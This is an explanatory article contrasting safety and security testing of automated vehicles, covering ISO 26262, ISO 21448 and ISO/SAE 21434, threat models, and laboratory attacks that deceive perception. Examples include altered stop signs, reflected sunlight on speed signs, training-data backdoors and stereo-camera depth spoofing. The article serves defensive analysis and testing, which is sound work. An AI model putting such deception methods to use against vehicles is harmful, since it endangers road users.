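# Security testing of automated vehicles and how it differs from safety testing

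## Automated driving, safety testing and security testing: the basic terms

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which sensors and software do some or all of the driving. In safety testing, engineers look for dangerous behaviour that arises in ordinary use, because a part fails or the software handles a scene badly, and estimate how often it will occur. In security testing, testers act as attackers and look for ways to cause dangerous behaviour by deceiving the vehicle or breaking into its systems. The two kinds of testing have separate standards and vocabularies, although they often examine the same cameras, software and brakes.

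### One moment of driving

A driverless taxi is travelling along a city street at 40 km/h, or about 11 metres per second. Eighteen metres ahead, a pedestrian steps out from behind a delivery van at the kerb.

Many driverless cars sense their surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by bouncing laser light off surfaces. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a company post from the largest American operator of driverless taxis, lidar captures three-dimensional shape, cameras capture lettering and colour (road signs, traffic lights), and radar measures speed and keeps working through rain, fog and dust. Perception software turns these measurements into a list of objects with positions and speeds. It detects a pedestrian, for example, and tracks them by linking each new detection to earlier ones. Meanwhile, localization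 software works out where the car is by comparing sensor readings and satellite positioning with a stored map.

Prediction software then forecasts where the pedestrian and other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning software computes a path and a speed, which in this case bring the car to a hard stop before it reaches the pedestrian. Control software converts that plan into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes this chain as the field's classical architecture.

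When the car brakes, the next camera image differs from the one it would have captured at full speed. Driving is therefore a loop, which repeats many times a second. At ten cycles a second, the taxi travels 1.1 metres per cycle. Missing the pedestrian once uses up about a metre of the distance available, while twenty misses in a row use up 22 metres, which is more than the taxi has.

### Driver assistance and driverless operation

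The usual scale of driving automation comes from SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021); SAE is an association of engineers. ISO (2022), the International Organization for Standardization, reproduces the scale in its standard ISO 21448 as a division of labour:

| Level and name | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | No sustained driving | Drives |
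| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, in limited conditions | Handles the other of the two and watches the road |
| 2, partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed, in limited conditions | Watches the road and steps in when needed |
| 3, conditional driving automation | Also watches the road and responds to it, in limited conditions | Stands ready to take over |
| 4, high driving automation | Also copes by itself when something goes wrong, in limited conditions | Nothing, while those conditions hold |
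| 5, full driving automation | The same as at Level 4, but without limits on the conditions | Nothing |

The important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 and below, the product is driver assistance, and a person must watch the road. At Level 3 and above, it is an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. SAE points out that the level describes the feature in use at a given moment, not the car. Automatic emergency braking is outside the scale because it intervenes only momentarily, though it also depends on perception software.

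Both kinds of product are on the road in 2026. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Tesla sells private owners a feature called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which changes lanes and makes turns but still requires a driver to monitor the road (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*). By August, Tesla's taxis in Austin, Texas, appeared to be running without supervision (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). Mercedes-Benz plans the first American release of its own point-to-point assistance for December, in a few Californian cities (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*).

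In practice, people use these terms more loosely than the standards define them. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that supervised systems of this kind carry out 100% of the driving task, whereas ISO counts monitoring the surroundings as part of that task and, at Level 2, assigns it to the driver. The stricter usage is better for testing. If an attack makes a Level 2 car swerve, an attentive driver may still correct it, so a full test has to include that driver. An empty Level 4 taxi has no driver to correct the swerve.

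### Modular and end-to-end designs

In a modular design, engineers build each stage of the chain separately, and each stage passes on a result that a person can inspect, such as a list of objects or a predicted path. In an end-to-end design, a neural network (a program whose behaviour comes from training examples rather than written rules) turns sensor data directly into steering and acceleration commands.

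Tesla replaced its hand-written driving code with a single end-to-end network in 2024, as Nebot and Berrio Perez recount, and Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Wayve and Waabi as developers taking the same approach. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on the security of AI in automated driving, is therefore out of date in saying that industry relies mainly on modular designs and keeps end-to-end ones for demonstrations.

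Waymo takes a middle approach, described in its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One network fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. Alongside it, a vision-language model, which handles images and text together, deals with rare scenes such as a burning vehicle on the road ahead. A third component combines their outputs and proposes paths for the car, and a separate validation layer checks every path before the car follows it. Waymo trains the networks jointly, so this design is also end-to-end in a sense. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes a Waymo researcher as saying that "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained, not how it is structured. The article also suggests that the rivals exaggerate their differences, since Wayve's diagram of its supposedly unified network contains a "safety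 expert sub-system".

Autoware is an open-source driving program that researchers and companies can adapt. It comes in modular, end-to-end and hybrid versions, according to the Autoware Foundation's *Open-source Physical AI*. Autoware's *Architecture 1.0* shows that the rule-based modular version is still the default. Autoware's *Architecture design* describes a future component that will check candidate paths and choose among them, but it does not yet run in release 2.0.0.

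The choice of design affects what a tester can measure. A tester can check whether the object detector missed a pedestrian only if the car has an object detector with an output to read. Most of the attacks in Shen and colleagues' survey target perception modules like this, so the results may not carry over to a car built on one large network.

### Faults, functional insufficiencies and attacks

A fault is a defect in a part or a program, such as a cracked connector or a line of code that does not meet its specification. Functional safety, the subject of the standard ISO 26262, means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems.

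A car can also behave dangerously without any fault, because of a gap in its specification or performance called a functional insufficiency. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that brakes because it mistakes a road sign beside a highway for a vehicle ahead. The system has no fault, but its perception software is not accurate enough. A triggering condition is the circumstance in the scene that exposes the insufficiency. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the subject of ISO 21448, is the absence of unreasonable risk from such insufficiencies.

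An attack is a deliberate act that makes the vehicle misbehave or exposes its data. A passenger may be unable to tell it from the other two. If the car brakes hard for no visible reason, the cause could be a failing radar unit, an unluckily placed sign, or a sign that somebody altered to make the car brake. The altered sign works only because the software already had a weakness, so the attacker supplies the triggering condition without adding a defect to the car.

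### Three routes into the system

An attacker can change the surroundings, interfere with a sensor, or break into the software or network.

An attacker can change a car's surroundings without touching the car. Published examples include altered road markings, printed patterns on signs, clothing or vehicles, and unusually shaped objects. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls these indirect attacks, because the sensors measure the scene correctly and the error arises afterwards, in the software.

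Interference with a sensor falsifies its measurements. Researchers have used laser light to add points to a lidar's picture of the scene, false satellite signals to shift a car's estimate of its position, and sound to disturb the motion sensors that steady a camera image. An attack is sensor interference if its signal is directed into the sensor, such as a beam aimed into the lens. Projecting a pattern of light onto a wall changes the surroundings instead.

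To break in, an attacker needs access to the car's computers, its communications or the developer's systems. Malicious code can alter the messages between perception and planning. An attacker who reaches the training data can plant a backdoor, so that the finished model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in view.

Of the attacks that Shen and colleagues catalogued from 2017 onwards, 63.0% changed the vehicle's surroundings, 27.8% interfered with sensors and 11.1% used software access. These are shares of the attacks that researchers have studied, not of attacks by criminals. The survey covered attacks on AI components, so it left out most of the older literature on hacking in-car networks.

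### Adversarial inputs and threat models

An adversarial input is one that a person has deliberately made or placed to cause a machine-learning model to produce a wrong output. In the simplest case, which is purely digital, the model computes an output f(x) from an image x, and the researcher searches for a small change δ such that f(x + δ) differs from f(x) in a chosen way. A human observer may notice nothing odd. On a road the problem is harder, since nobody outside the car can edit its camera image pixel by pixel. The change has to be made with paint, paper or light, and it has to remain effective as the car approaches and the angle and daylight vary. Shen and colleagues expect any serious attack study to close this gap between digital and physical changes, and their survey excludes papers that altered digital images without showing that the alteration was feasible in traffic.

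A threat model states the assumptions made about an attacker's aim, access and knowledge. In some studies the attacker tries to make a car run a stop sign. In others the attacker tries to keep it stopped in front of an obstacle that does not exist, which blocks traffic but may injure no one. Access may mean standing at the roadside, having a clear line of sight to a sensor, or having already compromised part of the software.

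Security researchers distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. In the white-box case, the attacker knows everything about the targeted system, including the design of its models and the parameters of its sensors. In the gray-box case, the attacker lacks some of this knowledge, typically the internal numbers of the neural network. In the black-box case, the attacker cannot see the car's internals, and either prepares the attack on a substitute model, hoping it will also work on the car, or uses a method that needs no model. Two-thirds of the attacks in Shen and colleagues' survey assumed white-box knowledge, 24.1% gray-box and 9.3% black-box.

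A successful white-box attack shows that a weakness exists, but not that a stranger could exploit it in a production car whose maker keeps the software secret. A defence that withstands a white-box attack has passed a demanding test. However, a defence that stops an earlier attack may fail against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it. Only three of the eight defence papers in the survey had tested against such an attacker.

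### What a test measures, and where it takes place

A component-level test examines one part separately from the rest of the driving system, for instance by running an object detector on a thousand images and counting the objects it misses. A system-level test examines what the vehicle does when all the parts run together and its actions change what it senses next.

Test results for one component and for the whole car can differ. A detector may miss a stop sign in most camera frames and the car may still stop, because the tracking software needs only a few good frames to keep the sign on its list. A miss at long range may not matter if the detector finds the sign in time for the car to brake. Errors can also grow, as when a small error in lane position moves the car sideways and the next image is taken from a worse position. An attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack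 had its intended effect, therefore means little without its unit, because success in 70% of camera frames is a very different finding from success in 70% of approaches to a junction.

Shen and colleagues found component-level tests in 90.5% of the works they surveyed and system-level tests in only 25.4%. For camera-based object detection, the most studied target, the share with system-level tests was 7.4%. Two years later, Curran and colleagues still complained that researchers seldom establish whether a sensor attack makes the car do anything dangerous.

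Tests of either sort run in several settings:

- **Recorded data.** The software processes stored sensor logs. This is cheap and repeatable, but the loop is open: if the software brakes, the recording plays on regardless.
- **Simulation.** A computer generates the road and the other traffic, and both respond to the car. The result depends on how faithfully the simulator imitates sensors and people.
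- **Hardware in the loop.** The car's real computer, or another real part, runs while connected to a simulated road.
- **Test track.** A whole vehicle drives on a closed course, where a collision can involve a foam dummy.
- **Public road.** The vehicle meets real traffic, and engineers count what happens. Staging an attack there would endanger people who never agreed to take part, so for security this setting yields mostly incident records.

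Waymo says that nothing replaces miles driven with no human in the car. Axios notes that the company has more of these miles than its rivals and stands to benefit from an emphasis on them. But the argument is sound for ordinary hazards, because traffic keeps producing situations that no engineer thought to simulate.

A mileage record is much weaker evidence about attacks. Suppose that some arrangement of objects appears at one in a million junction crossings and makes the car brake dangerously half the time. In ordinary traffic, that means one dangerous stop in two million crossings, which a manufacturer might reasonably accept. But an attacker who can set up the arrangement at will can cause a dangerous stop on half of all attempts. Even an accurate mileage record provides almost no information about this risk.

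Other safety tests do seem to apply to attacks too. If a car pulls over safely when a camera goes dark, it should do so whether mud or a laser blinded the lens. But some attacks have effects that mud does not. Curran and colleagues describe sensor attacks that can add or remove single objects, so a pedestrian could disappear while the rest of the picture stays intact. An attacker could also choose to blind the camera when the radar is unreliable. When are safety tests informative about a deliberate attacker?

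## How the standards divide faults, performance limits and attacks

Engineers who develop automated vehicles use ISO 26262 for faults, ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies and ISO/SAE 21434 for attacks. Each of these international standards rests on an assumption about where harm comes from, which affects what engineers rate and test.

A driverless taxi might drive past a stop sign without stopping at a city junction where crossing traffic has priority. A worn connector might have corrupted the camera image. The object detector might have failed to recognise the sign, even though every part worked, because the sign had faded and low sun was shining on it. Or somebody might have altered the sign so that the detector would misread it. The danger to the people at the junction is the same in all three cases.

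### Faults: ISO 26262

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, to road vehicles. The current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers random failures, such as a connector that wears out, and systematic ones, such as a programming error present in every car of a series. The first edition, published in 2011 and since withdrawn, expressly excluded the nominal performance of electronic systems, meaning how well they work when nothing is broken.

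The underlying assumption is that a car is safe as long as it does what its designers intended. This works for an airbag, because engineers can specify in advance when it should inflate, but much less well for a sign detector, because nobody can specify what every stop sign looks like in every light.

The worn connector is a clear case for ISO 26262. The hazard analysis, however, starts from the behaviour of the whole vehicle and leaves the cause for later. For the taxi it could run as follows:

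1. Engineers state the dangerous behaviour: the taxi enters a junction without stopping at a stop sign.
2. They pair it with a driving situation, here a city junction with crossing traffic.
3. They rate severity from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). A car hit from the side can kill its passengers, so the rating is S3.
4. They rate exposure from E0 to E4, according to how often a car is in that situation. A city taxi meets such junctions on almost every trip, which gives E4.
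5. They rate controllability from C0 to C3, according to how easily the driver or other people could still prevent the harm. The taxi has no driver and the crossing drivers have little time to react, so the rating is C3.
6. They look up the combination in a table, which gives an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL.

The levels run from A to D, and D has the strictest requirements. When all three ratings are at least 1, their sum determines the level. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management. The taxi scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so it needs ASIL D. In a Level 2 car whose driver can usually brake in time, controllability might be C2, and the total of 9 would give ASIL C.

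To rate exposure, engineers assume the malfunction occurs and estimate how often the car would be in a situation that made it dangerous. They deal with the probability of the fault itself afterwards, as a requirement on the design. At ASIL D, the target for random hardware failures that would violate the safety goal is fewer than one in 100 million hours of operation (10⁻⁸ per hour). Engineers calculate from the failure rates of the parts whether the design meets this target. They also introduce faults on purpose, for instance by corrupting the camera image, and check that the taxi detects the problem and stops safely.

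### Performance limits: ISO 21448

The faded sign involves no fault, so a car could satisfy ISO 26262 and still drive past it. ISO 21448 covers such cases. It applies to functions that rely on complex sensors and algorithms to understand a situation, from emergency braking to Level 5 automation. Under this standard, the faded paint and low sun are the triggering condition, and the detector's limited accuracy is the functional insufficiency. The functional insufficiency causes one part to produce a wrong output, known as an output insufficiency, which may or may not make the whole car behave dangerously.

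ISO concedes that a functional insufficiency could count as a kind of systematic fault, but keeps the categories apart because the remedies differ. Engineers find a fault by comparing the product with its specification, but that comparison will not reveal the problem with the faded sign if the specification never mentioned faded signs. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the separation because developers must keep two sets of activities and documents consistent. It also finds that ISO 21448 expects engineers, from Level 3 upwards, to break down a risk limit for the whole vehicle into performance figures for its parts, but offers little help in doing so.

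ISO 21448 uses acceptance criteria rather than assigning integrity levels of its own. Engineers set a criterion, such as a maximum number of accidents per kilometre derived from traffic statistics. They then choose a validation target that would show the car meets this criterion, such as an endurance run of a stated length without dangerous behaviour.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the taxi passes 20 stop signs an hour. One approach in 10,000 combines a faded sign with low sun, and the detector misses one in ten of these signs. In one miss out of 20, crossing traffic is close enough for a collision. The expected number of dangerous misses per hour is then

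20 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 1/100,000.

At a rate of one dangerous miss per 100,000 hours, a fleet of 1,000 taxis that each drive ten hours a day would have one every ten days. The developer could improve the detector, keep the taxis off certain streets at sunset, or have the software look up stop signs on a stored map.

Engineers can only do this calculation for conditions that somebody has thought of, such as faded signs. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) explains how the standard handles conditions that nobody has thought of. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Engineers reduce the known hazardous scenarios by changing the design, and look for unknown ones by testing in software, on hardware and in whole vehicles under varied conditions.

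ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse by people who are careless, confused or overconfident, such as a driver who falls asleep while a Level 2 system steers, or one who switches on a motorway function in a town. Its definition of misuse leaves out deliberate alterations to the system and any use intended to cause harm. Its scope clause also excludes cybersecurity threats and "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use.

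### Attacks: ISO/SAE 21434

*Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), also known as ISO/SAE 21434, covers attacks. It sets requirements for managing security risk in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, from concept until the vehicle goes out of service, but does not prescribe particular technologies.

Its definitions build on one another. An asset is anything of value, such as the braking software or a driver's personal data. Assets have properties worth protecting, including confidentiality, integrity and availability. A damage scenario is a harmful consequence for a road user. A threat scenario is a potential cause of that harm through the compromise of one of those properties. An attack path, or attack, is the set of deliberate actions that brings about the threat scenario.

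ISO/SAE also distinguish a weakness from a vulnerability. A weakness is any defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour, and it becomes a vulnerability if somebody can exploit it as part of an attack path. Whether a car has vulnerabilities therefore depends partly on what people outside the company are able to do. For the altered sign, a threat analysis could go like this:

1. Engineers name the asset and the property at stake, here the integrity of the perception software's output.
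2. They describe the damage scenario: the taxi enters the junction without stopping and a crossing car hits it.
3. They rate the impact. A glossary entry by the software company itemis, itemis' *damage scenario*, describes a scale of four steps from negligible to severe, applied from the point of view of the affected road users. Besides safety, the categories are financial, operational and privacy damage. A possible death makes the impact severe.
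4. They look for attack paths. Somebody could alter the sign, but could also break into the software and delete the sign from the list of detected objects.
5. They rate the feasibility of each path, from very low to high. One of the standard's methods considers the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment that an attacker would need. A sign on a public street offers plenty of opportunity, while a maker that keeps its detector secret denies the attacker inside knowledge. Medium would be a defensible rating.
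6. They combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. Then they decide whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it (for example through insurance) or accept it.

Impact corresponds closely to severity in the hazard analysis, and itemis describes the safety category as a deliberate link between the two. Feasibility has no counterpart there, because engineers can estimate exposure by counting junctions, whereas feasibility describes how easy an attack would be, and an easy attack may never happen if nobody wants to carry it out. Feasibility can also rise while the car stays the same, for instance when a researcher publishes a method that previously took an expert months to work out. The standard therefore requires manufacturers to monitor for new vulnerabilities until they end security support for the vehicle.

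| Cause of the missed sign | Standard | What engineers rate | Typical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty camera connector | ISO 26262 | Severity, exposure and controllability | Introduce camera faults and check that the taxi stops safely |
| Faded sign in low sun | ISO 21448 | Probability and severity of harm, against an acceptance criterion | Drive past faded signs in varied light, then search for conditions nobody listed |
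| Altered sign | ISO/SAE 21434 (disputed) | Impact and attack feasibility | Penetration testing, in which testers imitate real attacks |

### Which standard covers the altered sign?

A table in the introduction to ISO 21448 matches the causes of dangerous events with standards. It assigns an "attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities" to ISO/SAE 21434. But the altered sign also fits causes that the table assigns to ISO 21448: functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms, and effects of the vehicle's surroundings, which include passive infrastructure such as road signs.

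ISO 26262 is the least applicable standard, since no part of the taxi has malfunctioned. ISO 21448 fits better, because the altered sign exposes a functional insufficiency, and ISO's definition of a triggering condition does not mention how the condition came about. The standard's exclusion of feature abuse hardly applies, because a person who alters a road sign is not using the taxi. The only other exclusion that might apply is for cybersecurity threats, a term that is not among the standard's 34 definitions.

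The altered sign also fits much of ISO/SAE 21434. Somebody acted deliberately, and a weakness can be a "characteristic" as well as a defect, so an over-sensitive detector qualifies even if its code contains no mistakes. But a threat scenario must also compromise a protected property of an asset, so the classification depends on which asset the engineers listed. The altered sign compromises the integrity of the list of detected objects, because the list is now wrong, but it doesn't compromise the camera image, which accurately shows the altered sign.

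The drafting history does not settle whether the definition of an attack includes actions on a vehicle's surroundings. ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2020), a draft, defined an attack as a deliberate action or interaction with a vehicle system, a component "or its environment", which plainly covered road signs. The 2021 final draft changed this to a "set of deliberate actions" and named no target. The change may have been a simplification, so it is weak evidence that the committee wanted to exclude the surroundings.

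Several sources treat the altered sign as a security problem. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) notes that research on adversarial inputs is usually classed as cybersecurity, but argues for connecting it more closely with SOTIF. The survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) discusses adversarial attacks under security, which it calls a prerequisite for safety. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, uses a deceived sign-recognition system to illustrate its attack scenarios for automated driving.

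Researchers at the supplier Bosch classify the case differently. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) describe a car that fails to stop because an adversarial patch makes its network miss a stop sign, and they call the patch a triggering condition. They trace the error to brittleness, a neural network's tendency to change its output sharply when an image changes in ways that leave its meaning intact. Weather, lighting, sensor noise and attacks can all expose brittleness.

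Vandalism can be either a triggering condition or an attack, depending on intent. If a teenager covers part of a stop sign with stickers for fun and the taxi's detector misses it, the stickers are an ordinary triggering condition, much like snow on the sign, because the teenager did not have cars in mind. The same stickers in the same places are an attack if somebody else puts them there to cause a crash.

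In practice, an altered sign may go untested, because a SOTIF team can point to the exclusion of cybersecurity threats and a security team that looks for break-ins can say that there was none. According to *Differences and Synergies Between Functional Safety, SOTIF, and Cybersecurity*, an article from a company that sells tools for this work, both ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 require communication channels between safety and security staff, but neither describes in detail how to do the work jointly. Newer documents such as ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, add guidance without replacing the older division.

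### Why an attacker is different from bad luck

One argument for keeping attacks separate, which also limits the value of mileage records, is that an attacker does not have to wait for a rare condition to occur. In ordinary traffic, the rate at which a detector misses stop signs is the sum of p(c) × m(c) over all conditions c, where p(c) is how often a condition occurs and m(c) is how often the detector fails in it. For an attack, the relevant figure is the largest m(c) among the conditions the attacker can create, which can be high even when the average miss rate is low.

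Road-testing statistics also rest on an assumption that an attacker can break. Suppose the taxis have passed 300,000 stop signs without missing one. By a standard statistical rule, one can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below one in 100,000. But the rule holds only if the next signs come from the same population as the earlier ones. Abrecht and colleagues point out that machine learning depends on the same assumption, and that the assumption already fails in ordinary life, for example when electric scooters appear on the streets. A sign that someone has altered to deceive the detector violates the assumption even more clearly.

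Redundancy raises a separate problem. Suppose that the taxi has two cameras, that each has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing in any given hour, and that the taxi misses the sign only if both fail. The chance that both fail is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

If the failures are independent, a failure of the first camera makes a failure of the second no more likely. The chance that both fail is then 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 100 million, which is right at the ASIL D limit. If half of all failures instead come from a shared power supply and disable both cameras, the chance is 1/10,000 × 1/2, or one in 20,000, which is 5,000 times as high.

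ISO allows safety engineers to divide a strict requirement between redundant parts, each with a lower ASIL, only if the parts are sufficiently independent. It also gives an example of how a cross-check can fail. A system compares two temperature sensors and reports a fault if their readings differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors drift in the same direction, the difference stays small and the system does not detect the fault.

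Safety engineers look for shared causes that arise by themselves, such as heat, excess voltage or a bad batch of parts. The altered sign is a shared cause that somebody made on purpose. Both cameras photograph it, and if both feed the same detector, an image that causes the detector to misread the sign through one camera will probably do so through the other. P(B given A) is then close to 1. The figure of one in 100 million may still be correct for how often the two cameras break down together, but it does not estimate how often the altered sign would be misread through both.

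Using different types of sensor gives better but not complete protection. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* cites studies that found systems combining several sensors were also vulnerable. Even if two sensors share no weakness, one person could attack both at once. If each attack succeeds half the time, independently of the other, both succeed a quarter of the time. This multiplication is valid, but it uses the success rates of attacks, which nobody can work out from how often the parts fail.

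Redundancy can still make an attack harder. If the taxi also looks up stop signs on a stored map, altering the sign is no longer enough, because the map still shows it. The extra work for the attacker belongs in a feasibility rating.

Attackers also adapt. When a developer corrects a detector's failure to read faded signs, the risk falls and stays down, because the way signs fade does not change in response to the fix. This is why the search for unknown hazardous scenarios can make steady progress under ISO 21448. If the developer instead fixes the detector's response to a sign that someone has deliberately altered, an attacker may soon devise another alteration. The risk has still fallen if the new alteration takes more skill or time, but not necessarily in proportion to the number of weaknesses removed.

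### The argument that motive does not matter

The opposing argument is that an attack is simply one more triggering condition, so a separate analysis duplicates work. A crossing car hits the taxi just as hard whether the sign at the junction had faded or an attacker had altered it. On this view, severity and controllability are therefore the same in both cases, and so is the safety goal that the taxi should stop.

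ISO's definitions give this some support. When ISO adapted the definition of a hazard from ISO 26262, it replaced "malfunctioning" with "hazardous". Dangerous behaviour could then count as a hazard even without a fault. The new definition doesn't refer to motive either, so it could cover attacks if the scope clause didn't exclude them.

The argument is convincing for everything that happens after the detector makes its mistake, just as a safe stop after a camera is blinded works whether the cause is mud or a laser. Engineers can test safeguards such as a map lookup by removing the sign from the detector's output and watching what the taxi does. The same test covers both the faded sign and the altered sign, as long as the attack affects only the detector.

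Methods from security research could also help to find ordinary SOTIF problems in the detector itself. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* proposes using universal adversarial examples, which are changes that mislead a network across many different images, as stand-ins for bad weather and failing sensors. This is a research proposal in an area the review describes as neglected, and a detector that withstands artificial disturbances could still fail in real fog.

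Abrecht and colleagues treat the adversarial patch as a triggering condition, but they warn that different triggering conditions can produce the same wrong output and yet need different remedies. Adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked images, can make the network less accurate on normal images or less robust to some natural disturbances. It could therefore make a detector better at recognising altered signs but worse at recognising faded ones. If engineers recorded both failures only as "missed stop sign", they might not notice that one had become rarer and the other more common.

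The argument is weakest on likelihood. An engineer who lists the altered sign as a triggering condition has to state how often it occurs, which no traffic survey can measure. If the engineer uses the number of known attacks and there are none, the calculated risk will be zero. It seems better to use the causal model of ISO 21448 to describe how an attack on perception causes an error and how the error spreads, and to use the feasibility rating of ISO/SAE 21434 for the attack's likelihood.

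*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies a hazard analysis and a threat analysis to five weaknesses of the neural networks used in perception. The two analyses ranked some weaknesses differently. Implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air, seemed a fairly minor safety problem but a more serious security problem, because an attacker could provoke them to mislead the car. The threat analysis still rated that risk only medium, on the grounds that monitoring could detect such an attack. It gave a high risk rating to a sticker that makes a network classify a vehicle as empty road, and rated the attack's feasibility medium because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle.

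Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that all these ratings are their own judgements. They did not check them against incident data or with a wider group of experts. One of their reasons is also doubtful. In one threat scenario, an attacker places an object that was not in the network's training data in front of the car. They rate the feasibility as medium because such inputs are rare. Rarity is a good reason to expect few accidents in ordinary traffic, but it does not make the object harder for an attacker to put on the road.

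## Laboratory tests that deceive sensors and perception software

Most published evidence on attacks against perception comes from laboratory tests of individual components. Since 2017, researchers have disagreed about how far the results apply to a car on the road.

### The dispute over stop signs

By 2017, several groups had shown that a small change to an image file could make a neural network misclassify the image. Some changes still worked on a printed copy photographed from close up. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that these findings did not threaten object detection in vehicles. A car photographs a sign from many distances and angles as it approaches, so a change that works from only a few of them will cause errors in only a few frames.

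Researchers photographed stop signs from a car and altered the images by three methods to try to hide the signs from YOLO, a widely used object detector. They printed the original and altered signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints. From half a metre, the detector found 65% of the original signs but only 29% of those altered by the most effective method. From 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the originals and 27% of the altered signs, so the alteration made almost no difference.

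The experiment tested less than the paper's title suggests. Because a sheet of A4 is much smaller than a stop sign, viewing it from 1.5 metres is equivalent to viewing a real sign from only about five metres, and at that range the detector already missed most of the unaltered signs. Distance did not always weaken the alterations, since one set, aimed at a network that classifies signs, worked better from 1.5 metres than from half a metre. More importantly, all three methods computed a change for one fixed image. Lu and colleagues themselves asked whether a change could be made to work from most viewpoints.

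In December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that they had deceived detectors with physical objects, although their method needed large changes. Chen and colleagues published an attack called ShapeShifter in 2018. According to Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, the Faster R-CNN detector consistently labelled ShapeShifter's altered stop signs as other objects under physical conditions.

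The two sides had tested different kinds of change. The methods of July 2017 looked for a change δ that made the output f(x + δ) wrong for a single image x. ShapeShifter looked for a δ that made f(t(x + δ)) wrong on average over many transformations t, such as changes in distance and angle. Lu and colleagues were right that a change computed for one view tends to fail from another, but this did not justify the conclusion that nobody needed to worry, because an attacker could account for different views when computing δ.

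Distance and angle still limit physical attacks. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes tests that used light invisible to people to make a network misread traffic signs. The success rate fell at steeper viewing angles and greater distances, partly because the camera picked up less of the reflection.

### From image files to real objects

A mark on a real sign, unlike one in an image file, covers fewer pixels the farther away the camera is. An object of width W at distance Z covers about f × W / Z pixels, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If f is 1,000, a sign 75 cm wide covers 75 pixels at ten metres and 25 pixels at 30 metres. A painted detail one centimetre wide fills a pixel at ten metres but only a third of one at 30 metres, so the camera blends it with its surroundings.

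A change that deceives a detector in an image file may have no equivalent in paint or paper, because printers cannot reproduce every colour and an attacker cannot alter the sky behind a sign. The camera's processor also adjusts exposure and contrast before the detector receives the image, which may remove a delicate pattern.

Printing can also affect the result in ways unrelated to the attack. In the July 2017 experiment, the detector found only 11% of the unaltered signs when Lu and colleagues gave it closely cropped image files. It found 65% of the same signs in photographs of the prints, apparently because the signs stood out against the background. Without the unaltered prints for comparison, some of that improvement could have been mistaken for resistance to the attack.

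Some physical manipulations involve no edited image. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which Hsiao and colleagues reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h speed-limit sign, and a classifier identified it as an 80 km/h sign. Light and heat can also disturb the camera while it is forming the image. Several studies from 2026 have examined weaknesses at this stage, which researchers will miss if they only edit finished images.

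### Stereo cameras: errors in distance

A stereo camera is a pair of cameras mounted side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures its disparity, which is how many pixels its position differs between them. The distance is

Z = f × B / d,

where B is the gap between the cameras and d is the disparity. With f = 1,000 pixels and B = 10 cm, a disparity of ten pixels gives a distance of ten metres. If the software matches the point with a similar-looking neighbour and obtains five pixels, it will report 20 metres. A repeating pattern contains many similar-looking points, which makes this mistake more likely.

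Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used repeating patterns to change the distance that stereo cameras measured to real obstacles. They trace the weakness to the cameras' pixel sampling and calibration, both of which can affect how the two images are matched. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, the largest errors made an obstacle appear 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. Errors of this size matter because a car travelling at 40 km/h covers 12 metres in about a second.

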